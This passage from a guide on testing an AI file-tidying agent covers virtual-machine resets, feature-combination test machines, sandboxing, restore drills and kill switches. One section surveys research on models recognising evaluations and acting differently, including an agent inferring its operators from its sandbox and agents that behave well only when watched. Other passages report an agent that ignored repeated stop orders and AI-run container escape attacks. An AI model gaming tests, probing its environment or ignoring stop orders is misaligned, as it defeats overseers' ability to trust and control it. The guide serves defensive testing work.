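On macOS, reset times vary widely. Fu and colleagues keep changes in a temporary layer, as *LegacyWorld* does, so each virtual machine adds only about 1 GB to a shared 52 GB image, and a new one is ready in about 30 seconds. An earlier benchmark that copied the whole image each time needed about five minutes. Fu and colleagues report about 15 minutes for macOSWorld, a benchmark that runs directly on physical Macs in Amazon's data centres. At these rates, the resets for 120 trials in a row take one hour on the fast virtual machines and 30 hours on a rented Mac. The 15-minute figure comes from the developers of a competing benchmark, so a firm should measure the reset time itself before planning around it.

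Using more computers reduces the wait. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which introduces a model for operating computers, reports running *MacAgentBench* on 30 physical Mac minis. Even if each took 15 minutes to restore, one would become free every 30 seconds on average, but few firms will buy 30 computers for a test.

The fast virtual machines have a drawback too, because they lack the graphics hardware of a real Mac. Fu and colleagues removed every task that behaved differently on a virtual machine than on a real Mac. This was sensible for a benchmark, but the remaining tasks cannot show where testing on a virtual machine gives misleading results. The firm should keep a list of any tasks it drops for this reason and run them later on real hardware.

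A snapshot restores only the virtual machine. If the agent deleted 200 files from the synchronised folder, the online service still lists them as deleted, and it may delete them again from the restored machine as soon as the two connect. The tester therefore disconnects the network, restores the snapshot, puts the online folder back to its original contents, reconnects, and waits for synchronisation to finish before starting the agent. Using a new invented account for each run is cleaner if the service allows it. The tester also resets the stand-ins, because otherwise the next agent may find messages that the last one sent.

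### Choosing six machines out of 1,024

Testing requires more than one used-looking machine, because a fault may appear only when two features are present together, such as a junction that leads into a synchronised folder. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 2^10, or 1,024, different machines. Building and testing them all is impractical, but six suitably chosen machines are enough to cover every combination of present and absent for any two features.

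Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations: both present, both absent, only the first present, or only the second present. That makes 180 combinations to cover. Machine A has none of the features, so it covers every "both absent" case. Each feature is present on three of the other five machines, and no two features share the same three. There are ten ways to choose three machines out of five, one for each feature.

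This covers the remaining cases because any two groups of three chosen from five machines must overlap, so some machine has both features. The groups also differ, so each includes a machine that the other lacks, and that machine has only one of the two features. Six machines with randomly chosen features would miss about 32 of the 180 combinations on average. An eleventh feature would require a seventh machine.

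For the tidying agent, the six Windows machines could look like this:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction inside Documents | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Documents synchronised online | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Workbooks that draw on other files | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Spreadsheet from Documents open in Excel | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
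| Unsaved text in a new document | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| 50,000 files instead of 500 | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Less than 10 GB free | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Downloads redirected to a second drive | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Paths longer than 260 characters | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Backup program running | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The method works only if each feature can be present or absent regardless of the others. Unsaved work normally depends on open files, since a file must be open to have unsaved changes. In the table, the unsaved text is in a new document that has no file yet, so machine F can have it while no spreadsheet is open.

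The table also helps the tester find the cause of a failure. If a single feature always makes the agent lose a file, the loss appears on exactly the three machines that have that feature. If the agent loses a file only on B and C, the likely cause is a combination of two of these features: a junction, synchronisation and linked workbooks. The tester can find out which two by building machines that each have only one pair. If a fault appears only in some runs, the pattern will be less clear, and the tester has to repeat the runs before trusting it.

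Some faults occur only when a machine has three particular features, and six machines cannot cover every group of three. For instance, none of the machines above has a junction, a synchronised folder and a running backup together. The firm can add a machine for any group of three that worries it. It should also copy one or two of the actual laptops from its survey, with invented contents. These are better for estimating the pass rate in the firm than machines B to F, which each have six of the ten features, probably more than most employees' laptops.

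The Macs need their own table. It should list symbolic links instead of junctions, which Macs don't have, and replace the path-length limit with folders whose names the agent may repeat with different capital letters. It should also include the consent prompts for Documents and Downloads. The firm planned to have a technician answer these at installation, but a virtual machine makes it easy to test what the agent does when somebody has clicked "Don't Allow".

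## Checking whether the agent behaves differently because it recognises a test

Suppose the tidying agent deletes something without approval in 2 per cent of its test runs, and later does so on 10 per cent of the laptops. The laptops may have a feature that the test machine lacked, such as a junction leading out of Documents. Or the model may have recognised the test and taken more care there than in ordinary use. These two causes need different remedies, but the deletions look the same in both cases.

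If machine state is the cause, the tester adds the missing feature to the test machine, and the developers change the agent until it handles that feature correctly. If recognition is the cause, that work achieves little, because the agent already behaves well whenever the model infers that it is being tested. The tester then has to remove the signs of testing, or at least measure how much they raise the score. The firm should also rely more on limits that hold whatever the model infers, such as an account that cannot delete files permanently.

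### What an OpenClaw agent inferred about its sandbox

In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, describes an experiment with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails. Researchers ran OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to outside systems, and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it.

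The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the full name of an employee operating it. It also worked out part of AISI's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed an accurate timeline of some of AISI's past research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information. The agent combined this with what the model already knew about AISI's work and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

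AISI concluded that an agent that has learned such details could pass them on if a test lets it contact outside services, and that an agent that recognises a test may not behave as it would in normal use. It also warns that removing as much detail as possible may not help, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test.

The researchers had asked the agent to investigate, so the result shows what an agent can find out when it tries. An agent asked to tidy two folders would probably look around much less. AISI also did not measure whether OpenClaw behaved differently after reaching its conclusion. Still, the firm should keep its technicians' real names off the test machines, and it cannot expect to hide a test by deleting every clue.

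### Evidence that models notice tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study that followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. OpenAI returned to this stage in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). On alignment tests, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave, the share of attempts in which o3's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. On tests of engineering ability the share stayed at zero, although broader reasoning about graders and oversight increased on both kinds of test.

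Written reasoning only reveals awareness that the model puts into words. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore showed each of 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked directly which was which. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use ranged from 76 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 50 per cent. These figures are closer to an upper limit on awareness during a job, since a model may be able to answer the question when asked without ever raising it itself.

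*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with publicly available parameters. For every model, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity, scoring above 70 per cent on the same measure. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses did. The absence of any remark about testing in a log is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

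Developers' reports show similar signs. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card (a report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 records stated awareness of being tested rising from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

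Tests built from real usage are much harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having a new model write another. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and almost 100 per cent of traditional tests. OpenAI also replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with programming agents, using a second model to imitate the tools. When the second model had the original session, the project's files and other aids, a classifier could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones.

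The firm has far fewer than 120,000 sessions, but it can collect a few dozen requests in the words employees would use. "Can you sort out my Downloads, it's a mess" is a more natural start to a trial than a numbered list of requirements.

### Evidence that noticing changes what models do

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. The most direct way to check is to alter the internal activity associated with recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Anthropic doing this with Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. But those features might also help a model notice suspicious requests in real use, so suppressing them may have removed some ordinary caution.

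An agent can also behave differently in a test without mentioning that it is being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that they had trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. When they removed every detected mention of testing from the main model's reasoning, a gap of 7 per cent between the two settings remained. Because they had trained the model to behave this way, the experiment does not show how common such gaps are, but it does show why testers should measure what an agent does rather than what it writes about testing.

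Evidence from models without such training is mixed. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, both in their original form and with various sentences added. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests, 13.2 per cent when an added sentence said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when it said that the situation was real. The wording clearly affected the models, but they did not simply behave better when told they were being tested.

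Other results suggest small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five showed a difference in compliance of more than 1 per cent, and a 2026 study that found little effect from stated awareness. In one of OpenAI's alignment tests, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but there was no significant net change in how often it misbehaved. By contrast, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports a significant effect on safety behaviour, and the effect differs between models.

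Nearly all of this research concerns harmful requests or temptations to deceive, so it doesn't tell the firm how much recognising a test changes the rate of careless file deletion. Recognising a test could make a model more careful because it expects to be graded, or less careful because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters, so the firm has to measure the effect in its own agent.

### A trial with four kinds of machine

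Most test environments both look like tests and lack the consequential state of a used computer. A two-by-two trial separates the two effects by testing every combination. Nayan and colleagues used a similar design to separate a prompt's format from its purpose, and found that some models had mostly been detecting the format. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64 per cent at recognising tests on ordinary data, but 49 per cent, no better than guessing, when real requests could also look like benchmark questions.

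The firm can build four versions of its Windows virtual machine:

- **Clean, with signs of testing:** 500 files and no links, under a user called "test01", with "agent_eval" in the folder path and no browsing history.
- **Clean, without signs:** the same 500 files, but on what looks like a laptop that Maria Lopez received last week, with a believable folder path and a few days of browsing.
- **Used, with signs:** 50,000 files, junctions, linked workbooks and live sessions on the stand-in services, again under "test01" and with no browsing history.
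- **Used, without signs:** the same files, links and sessions, with Maria Lopez's name and a full history made in the way already described.

The signs must not alter the job itself. Paths should have the same length on all four machines, because a longer one could break a command. File dates are part of the job if the agent uses them to choose between copies, so the tester should keep them the same across each pair. Microsoft found that folder names can also change how carefully an agent works for reasons unrelated to testing, so it is better to rotate several names of each kind.

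Every machine receives the same request, model and harness, and the tester runs them in random order, so that a change at the model's provider affects all four alike. A run counts as a failure if the before-and-after comparison shows any deletion other than a planted duplicate. With 400 runs on each machine, the invented results might be:

| Runs with an unapproved deletion | With signs of testing | Without signs |
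|---|---|---|
| Clean machine | 8 of 400 (2%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Used machine | 36 of 400 (9%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

Moving from a clean machine to a used one adds 7 points, with or without signs of testing (9 − 2 and 10 − 3). Removing the signs adds 1 point on either machine (3 − 2 and 10 − 9). The full gap between the developers' kind of test and something close to real use is 8 points. On 300 laptops, that would mean 24 more failures than expected from the clean test, about 21 of them due to the machine's state. The firm should therefore work on links, volume and live sessions before it spends money on making Maria Lopez more convincing.

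The two effects do not always simply add together. If the last figure were 16 per cent instead of 10, removing the signs would add 1 point on the clean machine but 7 on the used one, perhaps because the agent checks junctions carefully only when it suspects a test. In that case, the firm could not assign each cause a fixed share of the gap and would have to report all four rates.

With 400 runs per machine, each average effect has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. The effect of state therefore lies between roughly 5 and 9 points, while the effect of signs could range from a 1-point reduction to a 3-point increase. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 1-point effect, the firm would need about 4,300 runs on each machine. It has little need for that precision, because knowing that the effect of signs is no more than about 3 points is enough to set its priorities.

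### If realism can never be complete

An invented machine may never be perfectly realistic. AISI's agent kept finding clues after researchers had tried to remove them, and a model may notice something about Maria Lopez's laptop that no human tester would think of. If so, "without signs" in the column heading would mean "with fewer signs".

The trial can be useful even if the model still sometimes recognises the test, as long as we greatly change how often it does so and then measure whether the agent's behaviour changes too. If removing obvious signs such as "agent_eval" changes the deletion rate by only 1 point, the faint ones that remain probably matter little.

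This reply fails if the model recognises the test almost as often without the signs. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of runs with them and 85 per cent without. The 1-point difference in deletions then comes from a 10-point difference in recognition, so going from no recognition to recognition in every run might change the deletion rate by 10 points. If the model mistook only 5 per cent of real jobs for tests, the rate on used laptops would be about 18 per cent instead of 10, or 54 laptops instead of 30. The margin of error would also grow tenfold, making the estimate nearly useless. If removing the signs had cut recognition from 95 to 5 per cent, the full effect would be only about 1.1 points.

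So the tester has to estimate separately whether the agent recognised the test. One way is to give the model some of the logs in a new conversation and ask whether each came from a test, since asking during the run would itself be a sign of testing. Li and colleagues found that a question that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another, so the tester should try several questions. They also point out that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

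Even on a realistic machine, the task can reveal that the agent is being tested. In AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, researchers took summaries of their own staff's work with Claude Code and ran them in a simulated company. Models could not reliably tell these runs from the real ones, but when asked, they could still identify scenarios designed to test alignment. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly attributes awareness to how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is. Tidying two folders is an ordinary request, so the agent is less likely to recognise the firm's trial as a test. A trial that also leaves a list of payroll passwords next to a suspicious email would be easier to recognise, and its result would be less trustworthy.

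Tests on invented machines cannot detect an agent that behaves carefully until it is sure nobody is watching. It would treat all four versions as supervised work, so the trial would show no effect from the signs. Testing in a virtual machine therefore cannot rule out such an agent, but the firm can limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions and keeping backups the agent cannot reach. OpenAI describes a related risk, a model that behaves well only where it expects monitoring.

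## Trials on real hardware, from a spare machine to the user's own

In a virtual machine, the firm can test what the tidying agent does with Maria Lopez's files, but not what happens when an employee closes the laptop lid halfway through the job. That test needs a physical laptop, and eventually the firm has to let the agent work on one that somebody uses every day. Physical trials take longer to set up and reset, and a mistake can do lasting harm, so the firm should use them only for what it can't test in a virtual machine.

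### What only a physical laptop can show

For a job that moves thousands of files, sleep is probably the most important difference. A sleeping laptop pauses its programs and usually drops its network connections. When it wakes, the harness may carry on, stop with an error, or restart on half-sorted folders. The tester can close the lid at several points in a job, open it ten minutes later and check the files. Agent software can also prevent sleep. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the guide to a Windows preview, lists a fault that kept the computer awake while Microsoft's Copilot agent had an active conversation. A laptop with this fault might get hot and drain its battery in an employee's bag.

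Laptops also slow down when they are hot or short of power. Computing checksums for 50,000 files keeps the processor and disk busy, so a job that takes 50 minutes in a virtual machine may exceed its one-hour limit on a laptop running on battery. If the harness then kills a script while it is moving files, the time limit is the cause of any damage to them.

External devices cause other faults. Windows can give an external drive a different letter when someone reconnects it, so a script that refers to "drive E" may write to the wrong disk. Graphics cards and their drivers matter mainly to agents that work through the screen, because connecting a monitor can move or rescale a window between the agent's screenshot and its click. The tidying agent uses file commands, so the firm needs few trials with monitors but several in which somebody unplugs a drive during a copy.

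A virtual machine can run the same security software as a laptop, but a firm may apply stricter rules to staff laptops than to test machines, so a script that finished in the virtual machine may stop partway on a laptop.

Many business laptops encrypt the disk and keep the key in a security chip, which releases it only if the startup software has not changed. A virtual machine can emulate this chip, but it cannot show whether a firmware update on a particular laptop model will make the computer demand a recovery key at the next start. Some login keys also never leave the chip, so they will not work from a copy of the disk on another laptop. The tester should make sure the firm has a working recovery key before the first trial.

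### Timing on real and emulated graphics cards

Testers can measure some effects of hardware once and then imitate them. Nguyen did this in November for agents that repair Python software, as described in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026). A competition ran its entries on servers with four L4 graphics cards, but Nguyen's rented machine produced responses faster. The test runner therefore delayed each model response until it had taken 0.15 + 0.032c + 0.0007n seconds, where c is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model wrote and n is the number of new tokens it read. This formula, which came from logs of real four-card servers, gives about 17.6 seconds for a response of 500 tokens after 2,000 new ones.

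Two versions of the agent then attempted some of the tasks again on real four-card servers:

| Agent version | Tasks | Mean time, real cards | Mean time, emulated | Solved, real cards | Solved, emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SH5 | 10 | 280 s | 292 s | 6 | 3 |
| SH6 | 24 | 289 s | 314 s | 14 | 17 |

The real times were within 4 and 8 per cent of the emulated ones. The solved counts moved in opposite directions, and they cannot show whether emulation affects success. Each agent version attempted each task only once per setting. The ten tasks were a deliberately hard mix, and the 24 were chosen partly on the basis of earlier results, which favours the emulated count.

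The comparison used servers in a data centre, with no lid, battery or user. It shows that one property, the length of a job, can carry over from an emulation to real hardware if the emulation is based on measurements of that hardware. The firm could similarly measure how long the synchronisation program locks a file on a real laptop, add that delay to the virtual machine, and compare a few physical runs with the virtual ones.

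### Resetting a laptop

A technician can erase a spare laptop's disk and reinstall Windows in an afternoon, but this replaces only what is on that disk. Any changes the agent or the tester made to firmware settings, keys in the security chip, or files on an external drive will remain.

Changes to online accounts also survive a reset of the machine. If an agent registers the laptop as a trusted device or adds a mail-forwarding rule, the online service stores the change. Browser sync can restore extensions and settings as soon as someone signs in. The next trial may then start with changes left by the last agent.

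Installing the agent changes the laptop too. On Windows, OpenAI's Codex creates two local accounts, adds firewall rules and changes the permissions of some folders, according to *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* by OpenAI engineer Wiesen. Microsoft's preview sometimes left agent account profiles behind after a conversation ended. On a Mac, Codex can optionally work while the screen is locked, and OpenAI's *Computer Use* states that enabling this adds a plug-in to the process that unlocks the computer. The tester should therefore run the survey script before installing the agent, after installing it and after removing it.

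To reset the laptop, the technician restores a disk image, compares the firmware settings with a written record, and ends all sessions from each online service's settings page. Using new invented accounts for each trial avoids much of this work.

### Direct access and its limits

An agent can work directly on the user's files, in a virtual machine that shares a folder with the laptop, or on a copy whose changes somebody reviews before merging them. Current products mix these approaches, so the firm has to find out which one each of the agent's tools uses.

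OpenClaw's sandbox is optional and, according to its documentation, off by default, so the agent's commands normally run directly on the host computer. In February, Microsoft (2026) advised organisations to test OpenClaw only in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate physical computer, with its own low-privilege credentials and no sensitive data. It also recommended continuous monitoring and a plan for rebuilding the machine.

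Codex also works on the user's own files, but the operating system restricts what it can do. By default, it can read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in its working folder and cannot use the internet. Wiesen's team rejected Windows Sandbox, a virtual machine that Windows discards after each session, because a programming agent needs the developer's real project and tools. Windows Sandbox is also missing from some editions of Windows, as InfoQ (2026) reported in June.

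OpenAI's solution has Windows make two checks whenever a Codex command tries to change a file. The account that runs the command must have permission, and so must at least one identity on a short list. One of these identities exists only for the sandbox, and the set-up program gives it write access to the working folder and any other folders the user chooses. A command that tries to change a file anywhere else normally fails the second check, even if the user could change that file.

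Blocking the network was harder. In the first version, settings directed common programs to a dead address, but any program could ignore them and connect anyway. The current version runs commands under a separate account whose network access is blocked by the Windows firewall. Firms should check whether the operating system enforces each restriction on an agent, or whether the restriction works only if every program obeys it.

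Microsoft is building similar restrictions into Windows. Its 2025 preview gives an agent a separate account and desktop session, with access to six personal folders, including Documents and Downloads. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced an early preview of process isolation, which limits the files and network connections that model-written code can use.

These limits apply to commands and may not cover clicks. Some agents can operate applications through the screen, a feature called computer use. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that no sandbox separates Claude from the applications. Claude asks before using each application, but clicking a link in an approved one can open one the user hasn't approved. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that Cowork's prompt before permanent deletions does not cover computer use. According to OpenAI, changes Codex makes through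 an application may not appear in the list for review until the application has saved them and the project tracks them. The tidying agent doesn't need to click on anything, so the firm should leave computer use off.

### A virtual machine with a shared folder

Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, in an environment that lasts only as long as the session. Claude reaches the user's files through the desktop application and, apart from computer use, can reach only the folders that the user has connected. Some existing installations still run Cowork locally. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, these local sessions run shell commands and Claude's code in a Linux virtual machine, while the harness and its tools for reading and writing files run directly on the laptop. The virtual machine therefore contains only part of the agent. The firm's security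 software also cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so the firm would have to collect logs another way.

Sharing a folder opens a route through the isolation. In Nguyen's project, AI agents built a container system for running agent-written code, and AI agents attacked seven versions of it. No attack broke out of a container's restrictions, but nine serious ones succeeded through what the host shared with the container. In one version, the host's clean-up program followed links that the attacking code had planted. These versions had all passed their own scripted escape tests. On a laptop, the backup program or virus scanner might follow a link in the same way, so the tester should plant one in the shared folder and watch what the other programs do with it.

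There is a good case for keeping the agent permanently in the environment where the firm tested it. The firm could send each laptop the same virtual machine, with the same kernel, command versions and network rules as in the trials. Earlier results would then be much better evidence of how the agent would work on staff laptops. The main objection to a separate machine, that a programming agent needs the developer's own tools, hardly applies to an agent that sorts files.

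But the shared folder holds the employee's real data, including junctions, linked workbooks and half-finished reports. On most laptops, a synchronisation program also copies every change elsewhere. An agent with permission to delete files in the folder can destroy them as easily from inside the virtual machine as from outside. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes how an agent can read and change files anywhere inside an attached folder.

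The virtual machine also has to start on every laptop. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists Windows settings that stop Cowork's local version from starting, such as saving new content to drive D instead of C or keeping application data on a network share. The firm has laptops with redirected folders, so it should try the installation on them early.

### Working on a copy, and how TClone does it

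If the agent works on a copy, a wrong deletion does no harm until somebody merges the changes. Programmers already work this way. OpenAI's *Codex app features* mentions built-in support for worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project managed by Git. The copy has to be independent of the original. Craig's agent worked on a copy, but junctions in that copy led back to the live project.

A copy of the files still leaves out open windows and unsaved work. TClone, which Huang and colleagues presented in May 2026, copies these as well. The user's desktop must already run in a container on a modified Linux kernel. TClone then works as follows:

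1. It briefly freezes the desktop and records which programs are running, how they relate to one another and which files they have open.
2. It starts a second container and recreates the same programs there. The two desktops share their memory and file data at first, and the system duplicates a piece only when one of them changes it.
3. It unfreezes the original desktop so that the user can continue, and saves a lasting snapshot to disk in the background.
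4. It closes the copy's connections to outside servers, which could not tell the two desktops apart. The copy has to connect again.
5. The agent works in the copy. It can make more copies to try different approaches, return one to an earlier state, or discard it.
6. At the end, TClone replaces the user's desktop with the chosen copy or merges the changed files. The user can be asked to decide about conflicts and sensitive folders.

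Steps 2 and 3 save most of the time, because they let the agent start before the system has written gigabytes of memory to disk. Huang and colleagues found that, on a desktop PC, TClone made copies up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM, which runs virtual machines, and up to 3.4 times as fast as CRIU, which saves and restores containers. Whole tasks, including the time spent waiting for the model, finished up to 1.9 times as fast as with KVM and up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU. With 16 copies running at once, copying took about 10 seconds with TClone and more than 50 with CRIU.

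TClone also restricts what a copy can reach. Linux offers programs more than 400 system calls, or kinds of request to the kernel. People and agents doing typical desktop tasks used about a quarter of these calls and few of the machine's more than 100,000 files. TClone therefore records what each application needs while a person uses it, and allows the agent little else. These recordings can be too narrow, since agents also run scripts and automation tools that people rarely use.

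The experiments measured speed and memory use, not whether users lost fewer files. TClone runs only on Linux, so the firm cannot put it on its Windows laptops and Macs. It also relies on the user to review the agent's changes carefully before merging them. If a user approves a merge without noticing that the agent has deleted a photo folder, the photos are deleted from the real desktop as well.

The approaches compare as follows for the tidying agent:

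| | Directly on the laptop | Virtual machine with a shared folder | Copy with reviewed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong deletion | Immediate, anywhere the agent's account may write | Immediate, within the shared folder | None until the merge |
| Similarity to the tested environment | Depends on each laptop | High, apart from the shared files | High if the copy is in the tested virtual machine |
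| Main difficulty | Permissions must be right on 300 laptops | Links and synchronisation can spread damage | Disk space, and files that change before the merge |

Some laptops don't have room for a full copy. Five of the 30 in the firm's sample have less than 10 GB free. A list of proposed moves and deletions takes almost no space and gives the employee the same chance to object. A short program can then make the approved changes, after checking that each file's checksum hasn't changed since the agent looked at it.

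### Five steps toward wider access

The firm starts with a spare laptop and gives the agent more access in steps. It decides in advance on the condition for moving on from each step.

| Step | Newly exposed | What limits the damage | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spare laptop without personal data | Firmware, devices, the office network if connected | Invented files and accounts, a separate network | Sleep, power and device events; firmware settings; file changes |
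| 2. The same laptop with a restored copy of a real profile | An employee's private files | Consent, decoy credentials, no route to real services | Files opened, login attempts, blocked connections |
| 3. The employee's laptop, with the agent only proposing changes | Live logins and current work | An account that can read two folders and change nothing | Proposals, the employee's decisions and reasons |
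| 4. Write access to one backed-up folder | The real files in that folder | A fresh backup, a holding folder for duplicates | Each file's old path, new path and checksum |
| 5. Wider access | Documents first, then anything else the job needs | One addition at a time, approval for lasting actions | The same, plus the logs of any online service |

Testers should pull out cables, run down batteries and close lids in the first step, on the spare machine, because nobody loses anything if it fails. The harness should send its log to another computer as it runs, because a crash may erase the last entries if they are only in the laptop's memory.

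The second step uses a real profile, which goes against Microsoft's advice to use only non-sensitive data. The firm can justify this because an invented employee's profile lacks years of real clutter. A volunteer from the IT department could provide the profile after removing anything too private. The volunteer also has to agree that the company running the model will receive the contents of any file the agent reads.

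The tester must replace the credentials before the copied profile first connects to a network, because some saved logins may still work, although those that depend on the old laptop's security chip will fail. The synchronisation program is the greatest danger because, if it connects to the volunteer's real account, deletions in the trial can reach the volunteer's own laptop. The tester should start the restored laptop offline, unlink the program from that account, and then connect the program to an invented one.

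In the third step, the agent has read access to a laptop in normal use but should be unable to change it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a read-only mode in which Codex needs approval to edit files or run commands, and Anthropic lets users switch Claude to a manual mode and approve each change. A hurried employee can still approve the wrong action, so the agent's account should have no write permission. Even with only read access, the agent can fill the disk by opening many online-only files.

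Nobody will carefully review 2,000 proposed deletions, so the employee should check a random sample. If 20 of the deletions are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 about 96 per cent. The employee should also check every proposal that involves a linked workbook or a file changed in the past week. Asking why the employee rejected a deletion helps the developers, since "these are different versions" points to a different fault from "I want both copies".

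For the fourth step, Downloads is a better choice than Documents because it usually holds fewer irreplaceable files. The agent moves duplicates to a holding folder, which the firm empties a month later. Running the agent under its own account makes the log clearer, because Windows can then distinguish the agent's work from the user's (Microsoft, *Securing AI agents on Windows*, 2025). After each run, the employee should try to open and edit some of the moved files, since Windows may have kept permissions that do not suit the new location.

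An agent should get wider access only when its job requires it. The tidying agent needs only Documents and Downloads, so the firm never has to give it the shared drive, a browser or mail. An agent that needs a browser can act on pages where the employee is already logged in, and OpenAI warns that websites may treat those actions as the employee's own. That agent should work in a separate browser profile and use logins with as few permissions as possible.

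### Rehearsing a restore

The firm should test restoring a laptop from backup before the agent gets write access to anyone's files. On the spare laptop, the tester deletes the whole Documents folder, restores it and compares every file's checksum with a list made beforehand. The tester also checks that the links between workbooks work again. The tester measures recovery time from the deletion until an employee could get back to work, including the time spent finding the recovery key and waiting for a technician.

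Copying 200 GB at 50 MB per second takes at least 67 minutes, and usually longer if the data includes tens of thousands of small files. If a full restore takes three hours and the firm can do four at a time, restoring 30 damaged laptops takes 24 hours. The firm should not run the agent on more laptops in a day than it can restore in a day.

A proper backup keeps older versions of files somewhere the agent's account cannot write. A synchronised folder is not a substitute, because the service copies deletions and unwanted changes too. Davidov got his wife's photos back only because the service kept deleted files for 30 days. The backup should run just before the agent starts, since one from the previous night lacks that day's work.

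### Stopping the agent from outside

Most agents have a stop control, which is worth trying first. In Claude Code on a Mac, for example, Anthropic says that pressing Escape aborts a computer-use action. But this works only if the harness responds to the key, and Yue's agent kept deleting mail after she had told it three times to stop.

The firm therefore needs a way to stop the agent even if the harness doesn't respond to any messages. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* recommends being able to suspend the agent's local account and kill its processes while the user stays logged in. The company sells security products, but the advice is sound. A separate account makes this practical because an administrator can end every process under it, including scripts that would keep running after the harness closes. The administrator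 then checks for scheduled jobs that could restart the agent.

Disconnecting the network may not be enough, because it prevents the model from issuing new commands but a script already running on the laptop continues. The script that deleted Craig's files removed about 540 a second. At that speed, a script would delete about 2,700 files during a five-second delay. Holding down the power button stops the script but may damage files that other programs have open.

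A Cowork session on Anthropic's servers keeps running after the employee closes the Claude desktop application. It loses access to the laptop but may still be able to send mail, because its connections to online services run from the servers. To stop it from sending mail, someone has to end the session or withdraw its permission at the mail service.

The tester should try each way of stopping the agent while it is deleting dummy files, and record how many more files change after the order to stop. An employee without technical training should also try each method, using only the instructions staff will receive.

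Stopping the agent and restoring the disk do not undo what has already left the laptop:

- A recipient may have read an email within seconds of its arrival.
- A bank may refuse to reverse a payment, or take weeks to do so.
- Text that the agent has read has already reached the company that runs the model.
- Someone may already have used a leaked password.
- An online service may erase a deleted file for good when its retention period ends.

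TClone does not undo such actions either. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the copy's network access, delaying outside actions, or requiring approval for them. A mail server can hold the agent's messages until a person releases them, and a payment system can require a second person's approval. The tidying agent does not need to send mail or pay anyone, so the firm can withhold any login that would allow either.

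## Deciding when to move to the next stage

Before each step toward the staff laptops, somebody has to decide whether the results so far justify it. This is easier if the firm writes down, before the trials begin, what it wants to claim at the end. It can then compare each result with that claim and see what evidence is still missing.

### A claim and its assumptions

Singh and colleagues propose a form for such claims that separates what happened in the test from what the firm wants to conclude. For the tidying agent, the first part might read: "In a Windows container that could reach only the model, this model and harness sorted 20 sets of invented files correctly in 392 of 400 runs. A comparison of checksums showed no lost files." The second part is the claim about use, such as "the agent is safe on staff laptops". The test supports the second part only as far as six kinds of assumption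 hold:

- **Fidelity:** the test reproduces whatever the claim depends on, such as the way Windows locks an open file.
- **Coverage:** the runs include the events that happen in use, such as a disk filling up.
- **Observability:** the test script would have noticed a loss, including one in the online copy of a folder.
- **Containment:** the agent could not harm real files or people during the trial.
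- **Transfer:** what the agent did with Maria Lopez's files is a guide to what it will do with an employee's.
- **Governance:** a named person reviews the records, and it is clear how they affect the decision.

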